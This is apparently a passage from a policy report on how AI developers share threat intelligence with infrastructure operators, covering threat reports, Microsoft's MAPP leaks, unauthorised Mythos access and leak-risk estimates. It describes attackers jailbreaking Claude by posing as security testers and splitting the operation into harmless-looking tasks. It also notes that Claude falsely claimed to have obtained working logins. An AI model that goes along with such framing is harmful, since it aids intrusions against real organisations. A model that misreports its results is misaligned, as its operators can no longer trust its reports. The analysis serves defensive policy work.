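The case for a new centre is stronger for information that only AI developers have. Suppose a developer notices that somebody is using its model to write malware for one brand of pump controller. There may be no victim yet, in which case no ISAC member would have anything to report. Water utilities, refineries and food factories might all use the controller, and the developer may not know which centres to call or whom to trust there. It could instead send one report to an AI-ISAC, whose analysts would know both.

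Some attacks target the models themselves. An attacker might steal a model's weights, corrupt its training data, or find a jailbreak (a way to get the model to ignore its safeguards). An ISAC for hospitals is unlikely to employ specialists in any of these.

AI developers already share some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI companies and do not include water utilities. *FMF Information Sharing* says that members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. Another 2026 policy brief from FDD argues that AI companies remain cautious about sharing. Antitrust guidance leaves them at legal risk if the information reveals business details or affects prices, and evidence of distillation can include a lot of customer data. A new centre would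 not solve that problem unless Congress also changed the law.

Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would be another way to include AI developers in sector information sharing. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) covers a report that recommends this, with CISA as the lead agency. An AI-ISAC would then be an ordinary sector centre, and IT-ISAC's comparison with phishing would be much less persuasive.

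The centre's operator would have to keep it separate from official incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes information sharing as an ongoing and generally proactive exchange, and warns that confusing it with incident reporting could harm cooperation. A company that expects its warning to count as a formal report to the government will probably have a lawyer read it first, and the warning may then arrive too late to help.

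A small AI-ISAC could meet most of IT-ISAC's objections if its members were AI developers and it sent its warnings through the existing centres. Banks and hospitals would not have to join another centre or pay another fee. Free-riding might also be less of a problem than in a centre with thousands of members, because half a dozen developers would soon notice if one of them never contributed.

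## Threat reports from AI developers

AI developers already warn the public about attackers through threat reports, which describe how criminals and states misused a model and how its developer responded. Developers can draw on evidence that victims and ISACs could not collect. But Anthropic's November 2025 report on a state-linked espionage campaign included no technical traces for outside defenders to search for, and the company shared those privately with selected partners.

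### What a developer can see

A hacked company can examine its own network, and an ISAC can combine its members' reports. The developer of the model the attacker used may have the attacker's account details and instructions, along with the model's replies, for every target. Some of this evidence dates from before the attack, when the attacker was still choosing targets and writing tools.

The developer may learn of a theft before the victim does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who used one organisation's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack others. A company might overlook the extra usage on its account, while Anthropic can compare that usage with attacks it has seen elsewhere. But a stolen key makes the attacker look like a legitimate customer.

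Investigators can sometimes detect this kind of misuse without seeing the attacker's prompts, so Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* goes a little too far in calling AI vendors the only parties with sufficient visibility into it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, which criminals planned to use in a mass attack. Google concluded from the code's textbook-style explanations and invented severity score that AI had helped write it. Google did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, so it reached this conclusion without their prompts.

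Developers also have large blind spots. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the model's developer can't see what they do with it. Other attackers reach models through relay services that pool many accounts, which makes it harder to tell users apart. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so each developer may see only part of an operation.

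A developer also can't easily see the final damage. It knows what the attacker told the model and what the model reported back, but either can be wrong. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work. Anthropic's records could therefore show a successful break-in that never happened, and only the victim could confirm whether it did.

### The November 2025 espionage report

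Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

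The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. They divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. A real penetration tester might make the same requests, so Anthropic and OpenAI now vet organisations before relaxing safeguards for them.

The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At its peak, it made several requests per second, far more than a person could type. Anthropic did not publish the exact signal that triggered its investigation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the account logs also helped to identify the group, because it mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said other evidence pointed to China too.

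Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also informed industry partners, but did not say when. It published its report in November, about two months after the detection.

This account leaves out how many of the roughly 30 targets Anthropic contacted. A chemical company that kept the attackers out might not count as "affected", but it would still want to know that a state-backed group had tried to get in, because the group could return.

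The public report explains the stages of the operation and how people and AI divided the work. It names no victims and contains no internet addresses, domains or file fingerprints. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, one practitioner called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", and that the techniques were all familiar and existing tools could detect them.

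Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked for more detail on how it worked, including prompts, code samples and the AI's failures. Knowing where the AI failed could help defenders prepare for many groups, while an address of the kind Beaumont requested helps them find one.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and other organisations with which it had information-sharing agreements. He said the indicators were "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public", and CyberScoop's article gives no further reason. So some defenders did receive usable evidence, but that does not help a chemical company that has no such agreement and may not know that one is possible.

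By November the attackers had probably abandoned much of their old infrastructure, so blocking it would have achieved little. But companies could still have searched their September logs for the addresses and learned whether they had been targets.

### What a utility could do the same day

Threat reports from 2026 vary widely in how useful they are to a utility's security team. Google's report, published on May 11, names software that a criminal group had tampered with in late March, including Trivy, which scans for security flaws, and LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models. The tampered versions stole keys to cloud services. A small utility may use neither tool, but it could ask its software suppliers the same day whether they do.

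Google also matched the attackers' behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, so that security teams can check which of them they would detect. But Google did not name the administration tool that the criminals' AI-written exploit targeted. It described the tool only as popular, open-source and web-based, so a utility with several such tools could not tell from the report which one to update. Google said it had worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw.

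OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) is about propaganda. One group, probably based in China, used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The report might interest a power company's press office, but it would give the company's security team nothing to search for or block.

OpenAI does collect technical evidence in other cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that, in a case involving phishing emails, OpenAI disabled the accounts and sent indicators to industry partners. As in Anthropic's 2025 case, a defender had to be one of those partners to get the evidence.

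Anthropic's September 2026 report is much more useful to outsiders because it lists indicators for several groups. Energy companies were among the targets. Criminals who targeted one of them claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

| Report | What a utility's security team could do that day | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Check whether it would notice rapid automated scanning or the reuse of stolen passwords | Anything specific to search for |
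| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Ask suppliers about the tampered software, replace any exposed keys, and compare its defences with the listed techniques | The name of the flawed administration tool |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Nothing | Technical indicators |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Search its logs for the listed addresses and domains, look for the named malware, and secure its AI access keys | Assurance that the older indicators are still current |

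The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some of the indicators were probably months old. AI may also make indicators go out of date faster. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild it until it went undetected. A published file fingerprint could become useless against that group within a day. Descriptions of behaviour, such as the group's abuse of a legitimate sign-in method for cloud email, stay useful for longer.

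### Which private channels are in use

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement offers the clearest evidence of regular sharing among developers. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Progress Update* confirms that they have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts.

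These are the Forum's own accounts, and they do not include the number of reports or an example of an attack that sharing stopped. The agreement is designed to protect AI models. It lets recipients use the information for nine purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and finding weaknesses in their own systems, but does not explicitly include warning a hospital or utility. The Forum plans to add other AI companies and explore sharing with governments, which might eventually give operators indirect access to its information.

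CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) would suit operators better. It is a voluntary guide for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. It asks them to report early, even if they cannot complete its checklist. The checklist covers attackers' internet addresses and when they were active, the victims' sector, and the prompt that made an attack on a model succeed. CISA then checks and anonymises the information, much as an ISAC would. It can notify victims and warn other companies, as far as the sender's sharing label allows.

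CISA excluded risks to life, health and property from the playbook, so a developer that feared physical damage at a water plant would have to report that danger separately. The 2015 Act protects only information that counts as a threat indicator or a defensive measure, so it may not cover an attacker's full conversation with a model.

It is also unclear whether AI developers use the playbook. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had notified "relevant authorities", without naming them. CISA may have received the evidence through the playbook, in some other way, or not at all.

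A third channel was due to open by October 3, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the NSA, the Defense and Energy Departments and the director of national intelligence 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, testing models together and helping to vet staff. Their main aim is to protect American AI from theft, including by distillation, so any benefit to a utility would be mostly incidental.

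It is unclear whether the partnerships began on time, although related work has gone ahead. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were systematically copying American models. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies urged model developers, cloud platforms and resellers of model access to compare what they see. The NSA also invites companies to work with its Super Intelligence Security Center. But a public warning and an invitation are weak evidence that a joint programme has begun.

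Any such programme could also operate largely in secret. In August the NSA's deputy director discussed the government's voluntary model testing without naming the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

A developer's work with the NSA may also make foreign victims wary of sharing information with that developer. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. A foreign utility that tells Anthropic how attackers got in might reasonably ask whether the NSA will learn of the weakness.

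Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) proposes a new AI threat fusion centre. The Frontier Model Forum prefers to build on existing arrangements (*The AI Security Landscape*). The existing channels already separate developers' evidence from the operators who need it, so a new centre would help only if it could send warnings to those operators, directly or through their ISACs.

### Why developers hold back

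Privacy is a good reason to withhold prompts. An attacker's conversation with a model may contain passwords and personal data stolen from victims. If the attacker used a stolen key, the account also holds the real customer's work. But a developer can remove most of this data and still publish the address of a server the attacker controlled.

Developers may also fear legal consequences. The Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if companies think it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. When a model has carried out most of an attack, a victim's lawyers would want to know which requests its safeguards missed. The developer therefore has a reason to keep its internal analysis private, though a list of addresses would reveal much less about its mistakes.

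The effect on a developer's reputation is harder to predict. Admitting that a state tricked its model is embarrassing, but a dramatic case also advertises the model's capabilities and the company's monitoring of its users. Anthropic ended its 2025 report by arguing that the abilities the attackers used also make Claude crucial for defence. Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as its most notable and novel, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common such attacks are.

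Publishing evidence too early could warn the attacker. This matters most during an investigation, when a group that realises it has been caught can delete evidence and move to new accounts. GTG-1002 would have noticed the bans in September, so publishing in November carried less of this risk. The group could still have learned from a published list of its servers which ones defenders had missed. Details of how Anthropic detected the campaign would be more dangerous to publish, because other groups could use them to avoid detection.

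SC Media points out that victims may need to finish their own investigations before they comment, and that governments must coordinate before they publicly blame another state. These are reasons to delay naming victims and attackers, but they don't prevent a developer from quickly sending technical evidence to an ISAC. Anthropic published indicators in September 2026, which also suggests that the obstacles are manageable in at least some cases.

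### Reporting near-misses

A near-miss is an attack that failed or that somebody stopped in time. For example, when Google found the criminals' exploit, it told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the mass attack. The warning was useful even though there may have been no victims. Near-misses can also be easier to share, because fewer organisations have losses to hide or lawsuits to fear.

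Threat reports are especially valuable when attackers spread their work across several models. One developer might see someone researching a utility's staff, while another sees the same person writing a fake login page. Neither request proves much alone, but a shared email address or server could connect them. If both developers wait for a confirmed break-in before sharing what they saw, they will miss the chance to prevent it.

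The Forum argues that voluntary channels are better than mandatory incident reports for sharing near-misses. If the law required a report of every suspicious request, the important ones could be hard to find among thousands of false alarms. But under a purely voluntary system, a developer can keep quiet about embarrassing failures.

A reasonable rule would require developers to report confirmed serious attacks and encourage them to share near-misses when they have something another defender can check. A utility, for example, might be able to check a server address, a targeted product or a new way of stealing logins. A notice that somebody asked a chatbot about water pumps would take up its analysts' time without giving them anything to check.

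## Leaks from programmes of privileged access

Anyone who gives defenders early access has to trust them not to pass it on. The closest precedent is a programme Microsoft has run since 2008, which warns security firms about flaws in its products before it publishes the fixes. Microsoft expelled one member over a leak in 2012. It also investigated whether members had leaked flaws before major attacks in 2021 and 2025, but has not publicly confirmed that any did. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, though they are not known to have attacked anyone with it.

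### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft releases patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers and security firms used to start studying the patches at the same time to find the flaws they fixed. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) tells security firms about flaws early, so that their products can block attacks on customers who haven't yet installed the patch. The program has around 100 member companies, according to The Wire China (2025). At the time, most of them learned of a flaw 24 hours before the patch, and a smaller vetted group learned of it as much as two weeks before.

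The 2012 leak involved Remote Desktop, the part of Windows that lets people control a computer from somewhere else. Microsoft patched a serious flaw in it that March and two days later found public code for attacking the flaw. Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) notes that the details appeared to match what the company had shared with MAPP members.

Luigi Auriemma, who discovered the flaw, had better evidence of a leak. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the public code contained a data packet he had written and sent to the Zero Day Initiative, which reported the flaw to Microsoft. The code's author had therefore almost certainly seen the confidential report. The Initiative said it was "100% confident" that it was not the source.

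*MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced in May 2012 that a Chinese security firm, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its confidentiality agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the programme. Microsoft did not explain how it had traced the firm or exactly what the firm had done (Network Computing, *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*), so outsiders can't tell whether DPTech leaked the details deliberately. The known harm was small, because the public code could only crash a computer and a patch was already available.

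The 2021 attacks were much more damaging, compromising more than 60,000 email systems through flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server. TechCentral reports that Microsoft told its top tier of members about a critical flaw around February 18 and released the patches on March 2. Many of the break-ins came in between, on the last weekend of February. People familiar with Microsoft's inquiry said it focused on at least two Chinese members.

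The first attacks took place in early January, according to SiliconANGLE (2021), so a leak in February cannot explain how they began. It might explain why they spread so widely in late February, but the original attackers already had a working exploit and could have used it more widely before a patch arrived. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft said that it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company and that any programme member responsible for a leak would face consequences.

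In May 2025, a researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft warned MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and planned to release a patch on July 8. It saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw on July 7, according to Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

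Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers for at least some of the attacks, an accusation Beijing denied. The timing led several experts to suspect that a MAPP member had leaked the flaw. The three warnings went out 14 days, five days and one day before the patch. If a member did leak the flaw, it had probably received one of the earlier warnings, because attackers would have needed time to prepare.

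Microsoft said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause" and would not discuss the state of its investigation. The attackers could have found the flaw independently. The July 8 patch was also inadequate, and ProPublica reports that hackers bypassed it before Microsoft issued a stronger one, so some of the 400 victims might have been breached even without a leak.

### The limits Microsoft set

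Microsoft changed its rules without waiting to prove a leak. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that the company stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members would instead get a general written description when the patch came out.

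China's 48-hour reporting rule is one such law. The Wire China found that 12 of MAPP's 19 Chinese members also supported a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Ten of the 12 had to submit at least 20 flaws a year. A member in that position might pass on Microsoft's warning because the government expects it to, even if nobody at the company wants to help an attacker.

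Microsoft's current rules are slightly less strict. Members with a legal duty to report flaws now get general information six hours before the patch, but still no attack code. Other members get 24 hours' notice, or five days if they have a record of protecting customers and sharing data. Microsoft invites a few to test its guidance. China's reporting deadline is much longer than six hours, so the patch is public before a Chinese member has to tell the government about the flaw.

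MAPP also excludes companies that sell attack tools, including tools for legitimate penetration tests, but Anthropic and OpenAI give testing firms their less restricted models. Microsoft can be stricter because MAPP members only need to block attacks that Microsoft has already described.

The limits make protection worse for some users. A security firm with six hours and no sample attack has little time to build a defence and can't easily test it, and many of its customers may have nothing to do with the Chinese state. Microsoft would also lose information if it expelled these firms. It removed the Chinese company Qihoo 360 in 2020 because of US export controls, a year after naming it one of MAPP's top contributors. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that having Chinese members was "still a good thing" because it helped the United States see more of what China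 can do. Microsoft still lists Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies as members.

### Outsiders and Mythos Preview

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview for two weeks. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists the evidence as an account from one person familiar with the matter, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration makes it hard to dismiss the story as a boast by the group, although almost everything known about the group comes from Bloomberg.

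The leak came through a supplier. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from another company, Mercor. No launch partner is reported to have been involved, so better vetting of partners would not have prevented the leak.

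Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reports that Anthropic had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

The group used a copy of the model running on computers it did not control, and nothing in the reports suggests that it obtained the weights. It therefore did not leak the model, despite the headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. But the group reportedly still had access when the story came out, which suggests that Anthropic had either not noticed the group or not managed to remove it.

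David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get access, China already had it. The worry is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that China had access. A state would probably be better at getting access than the forum's members were, but it would also have to use the model undetected for the kind of work Anthropic was most likely to be watching for.

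### What can be taken back

The consequences of a leak depend mostly on what gets out:

| What gets out | Can anyone take it back? | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Yes, the developer can close the account or cancel the key | Any exploits and lists of flaws the model has already produced |
| A model's weights | No | A working copy that the developer can't monitor or switch off |
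| Details of an unfixed flaw | No, but a patch makes them useless wherever users install it | A way into every system without the patch |
| Threat intelligence | No, but much of it soon goes out of date | Knowledge of what defenders have noticed, and perhaps of who the victims are |

Hosting a model also helps defenders if an intruder gains access to it. A developer that keeps logs can see which programs the intruder examined and what flaws the model found, and can warn the programs' makers so they can fix the flaws before the intruder uses them. The developer has no such record if the intruder steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

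When details of an unfixed flaw leak, the maker's best response is usually to publish the patch early, as the PHP project did. This works only if the patch is nearly ready. A leak in the first week of PHP's ten-week repair would have left defenders with little to install. If a clearinghouse storing thousands of unfixed flaws leaked, every maker whose flaws it held would face this problem at the same time.

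An admitted member can also cause any of these leaks deliberately. Identity checks and strong logins do not prevent this, because the member is who it claims to be. DPTech had signed a confidentiality agreement, which gave Microsoft grounds to remove the company but no way to recover the information. A developer can likewise withdraw a member's access to a model, but would have to assume that the member has kept everything the model produced.

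A jailbreak of a public model can have a similar effect without any leak. Anthropic believed that the US imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the demonstration the company reviewed had identified only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

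### How risk grows with membership

Lindner thought a leak of Mythos was bound to happen, because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose each member of a programme has a 1% chance of a leak each year (an invented figure) and that the members' leaks are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* members leaks is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

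The chance is 39% with 50 members, about as many as Glasswing had at its launch, and 87% with 200, about as many as it had after its expansion in June.

The same calculation can also count people instead of organisations. If 5,000 people have access and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is again 39%.

A head start usually lasts less than a year, so the risk of a leak during it is lower than the risk over a full year. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of a leak within four months is 15% with 50 members and 49% with 200.

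The calculation also leaves out the developer's own suppliers, where the April failure occurred. If suppliers add a separate 5% chance of a leak, the risk is 5% before the programme admits any members and 43% with 50 members.

Members' leaks are unlikely to be independent. Companies often rely on the same contractors, cloud services and login software, and the same law applies to every Chinese member of MAPP. Suppose the 200 members fall into ten groups of 20, and each group shares a contractor whose failure would expose all 20. If each contractor has a 1% chance of failing in a year, each member's risk is still 1%. The chance of at least one leak is about 10%, compared with 87% if members leaked independently, but any leak now exposes at least 20 members. On average, two members are exposed per year in both cases.

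Attackers can, however, raise the risk. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that defenders with access to highly capable models will be valuable targets. A thief needs only one working login and can try one member after another until they get it. The 1% figure would then be too low for a member with weak security, and the risk to every member would rise as the model became more valuable to steal. The number of members therefore matters less than which ones they are and what they share.

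### Why a leak need not end the head start

The programme's chance of failing is lower than its 87% chance of a leak, because most leaks would reach only one group of outsiders, and every other attacker would still have to wait for a comparable model. The developer can also cut off access once it notices the leak. The recipients may not be attackers at all, as the forum's members apparently weren't.

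Suppose a programme gives defenders a four-month head start and, two months in, a criminal gang gets a stolen login that works for a week. Defenders have already had two months to fix flaws, and they keep their lead over other gangs for the remaining two. But that week of access could still be harmful. Mythos Preview could produce an exploit overnight, so a skilled gang might collect many and save them for later.

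Theft of the model's weights would damage defenders' head start the most, especially if the thief published them. Any attacker with suitable hardware could then run the model, and neither the developer nor a government could stop them. If a state stole the weights and kept them secret, other attackers would gain nothing, but defenders might not realise they had lost their lead over that state. This could create the offensive overhang that *Asymmetry by Design* warns about. That risk is a reason to let more defenders use the model through the developer's servers, as long as the extra logins don't make the weights easier to steal.

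### What the controls cost defenders

Logging is the main way to notice misuse. In April, filters designed to recognise attacks might have missed the forum group, because its requests reportedly had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Records of who logged in, from where and how often might have been more useful. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that such data can reveal unauthorised use without exposing the content of anyone's work, so defenders lose little privacy.

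Reading the content itself has other drawbacks besides the risk of storing defenders' secrets. Amazon's Bedrock service, through which many companies use Claude, doesn't yet support the human review of flagged requests that Anthropic normally requires. Bedrock customers can join the Cyber Verification Program only if they have an exemption from data retention. A hospital that runs everything on Bedrock might have to set up a separate service to get access. *Asymmetry by Design* also warns that developers have a commercial incentive to monitor less than their competitors.

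Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. A key that expires after seven days will work for another three and a half days on average if the theft happens at a random moment. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used a stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that to a week at most, unless they could steal the replacements too. But expiry doesn't stop an insider who can keep logging in, such as the contractor's employee in April.

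The burden of replacing expiring keys falls mainly on small organisations. An automated scan stops if nobody replaces its key in time. Anthropic is phasing out long-lived keys and recommends replacing them with a system that issues temporary credentials automatically. A large bank can set this up easily, but it may be a serious obstacle for a utility with one security specialist.

Caps on users reduce the number of people who could leak access or lose a login. If 200 organisations each filled all 75 places allowed under Red Team Access, 15,000 people would have the model. If each person had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 78%. With 25 places per organisation, as under Specialized Access, it would be 39%. In both tiers, an organisation can add only people from the team named in its application, so it could not quickly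 give access to outside specialists or staff from another department during a large attack, when it would most need them.

Developers could also restrict where people use the model. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that the riskiest models might be available only on secure terminals inside controlled buildings. This would make it much harder to share a login over the internet. But it would also exclude most hospitals and utilities, and slow down an expert responding to an attack from home at night.

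Sharing only outputs removes the risk that a customer will leak access to the model, though a report of unfixed flaws can still leak. Microsoft's written descriptions are a version of this control, and they show its drawback, since a security firm learns that a flaw exists but not how to test its defence against it. The simulated attacks that *Asymmetry by Design* proposes would be more useful, because an organisation would get results specific to its own network without handling the model. But somebody has to carry out each test, so fewer organisations could get one, and those that did would have to let the tester into their systems.

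Cutting off access is the quickest control and the most disruptive. The US government's order, which reached Anthropic on June 12, applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A week later, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, a firm that protects industrial control systems, could still use the older Mythos Preview. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost access. An attacker who already had exploits from one of the disabled models would have kept them, while defenders who had been using those models to find and fix flaws had to stop.

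## Who is left out, and charges of favouritism

A small programme is less likely to leak, but it excludes more defenders. Most of Glasswing's first places went to large American companies, while CISA, the Federal Reserve and the European Union had to wait. Anthropic chose the first partners itself. By late June the US government was deciding which customers could use Mythos 5 and reviewing OpenAI's list for GPT-5.6. Neither the companies nor the government explained most individual choices, so the known facts neither establish favouritism nor rule it out.

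### Who got in, and who decided

All twelve launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and Ee and Kraprayoon describe the whole first group as heavily weighted towards large US firms. But Britain's AISI tested the model, and The Next Web reports that some UK financial institutions had access before June.

The group Anthropic added on June 2 was more international. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries, including Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America. A week later, BT became the first UK company to confirm that it had joined, according to Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026).

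| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 12 launch partners and more than 40 others have Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations can join | Anthropic, after talks with the US government and others |
| June 12 | All customers lose Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic then cut off everyone |
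| June 26 | More than 100 US institutions can use Mythos 5 again | The Commerce Department |
| June 26 | About 20 partners get GPT-5.6 | OpenAI proposed names and the White House responded |
| September 10 | The EU confirms that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after talks with the European Commission |

### Governments that had to wait

Two weeks after the launch, CISA, which helps hospitals and utilities, still did not have Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The NSA, which attacks foreign systems as well as defending American ones, was already using it.

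The government may have caused part of this delay. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the two failed to agree on limits to military use of the company's models. Anthropic could still work with civilian agencies. But Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that when some of them asked whether they could use Mythos, the White House budget office replied that it was looking into the matter. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department was not applying its own ban consistently. CISA probably had at least indirect use of the model by July, when it was helping to run Gold Eagle.

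The Federal Reserve waited longer for access. In April it joined the Treasury in warning the heads of the largest US banks about Mythos, and JPMorganChase already had the model. On July 15 the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate he was still asking for access for the Fed and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said, according to a CNBC report carried in ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Warsh said he had raised the problem with authorities across the government, which suggests he thought the decision was at least partly theirs.

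The European Commission began asking Anthropic for access in April, and by mid-May the two had met four or five times without result. OpenAI had meanwhile offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to EU authorities. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026), defended Anthropic by suggesting that it wanted the best outside testers and few leaks, and that AISI had a proven record while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". This is a good reason to let AISI test the model first, but it does not explain why European banks had to wait to search their own software.

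Anthropic offered ENISA access to Claude Mythos at the end of May. ENISA had apparently never started using the model, although early reports of the June export order described it as losing access. On July 1 the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The order was one obstacle, but the two sides also had to agree on secure arrangements in Europe, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

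ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber when the Commission confirmed the agency's access to Mythos 5 on September 10, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). The agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Glasswing was 156 days old at that point, so if open-weight models trail by four to seven months, most of the head start had gone when ENISA received Mythos 5.

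### The dispute over widening access

In late April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House objected. Officials were worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In a statement printed in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was having "collaborative conversations" with the government about new members. The objection may have delayed the expansion, but a month later Anthropic admitted about 150 organisations, twice as many as it had first proposed.

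The export order of June 12 had a much larger effect. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that Amazon and other companies had warned of jailbreaks. It also reports that officials thought some partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, were too close to China. Amazon's cloud business was a Glasswing launch partner, so a member of the programme helped prompt the shutdown.

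Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". More than a hundred technology and security executives also asked for an end to the ban. They complained in a letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders".

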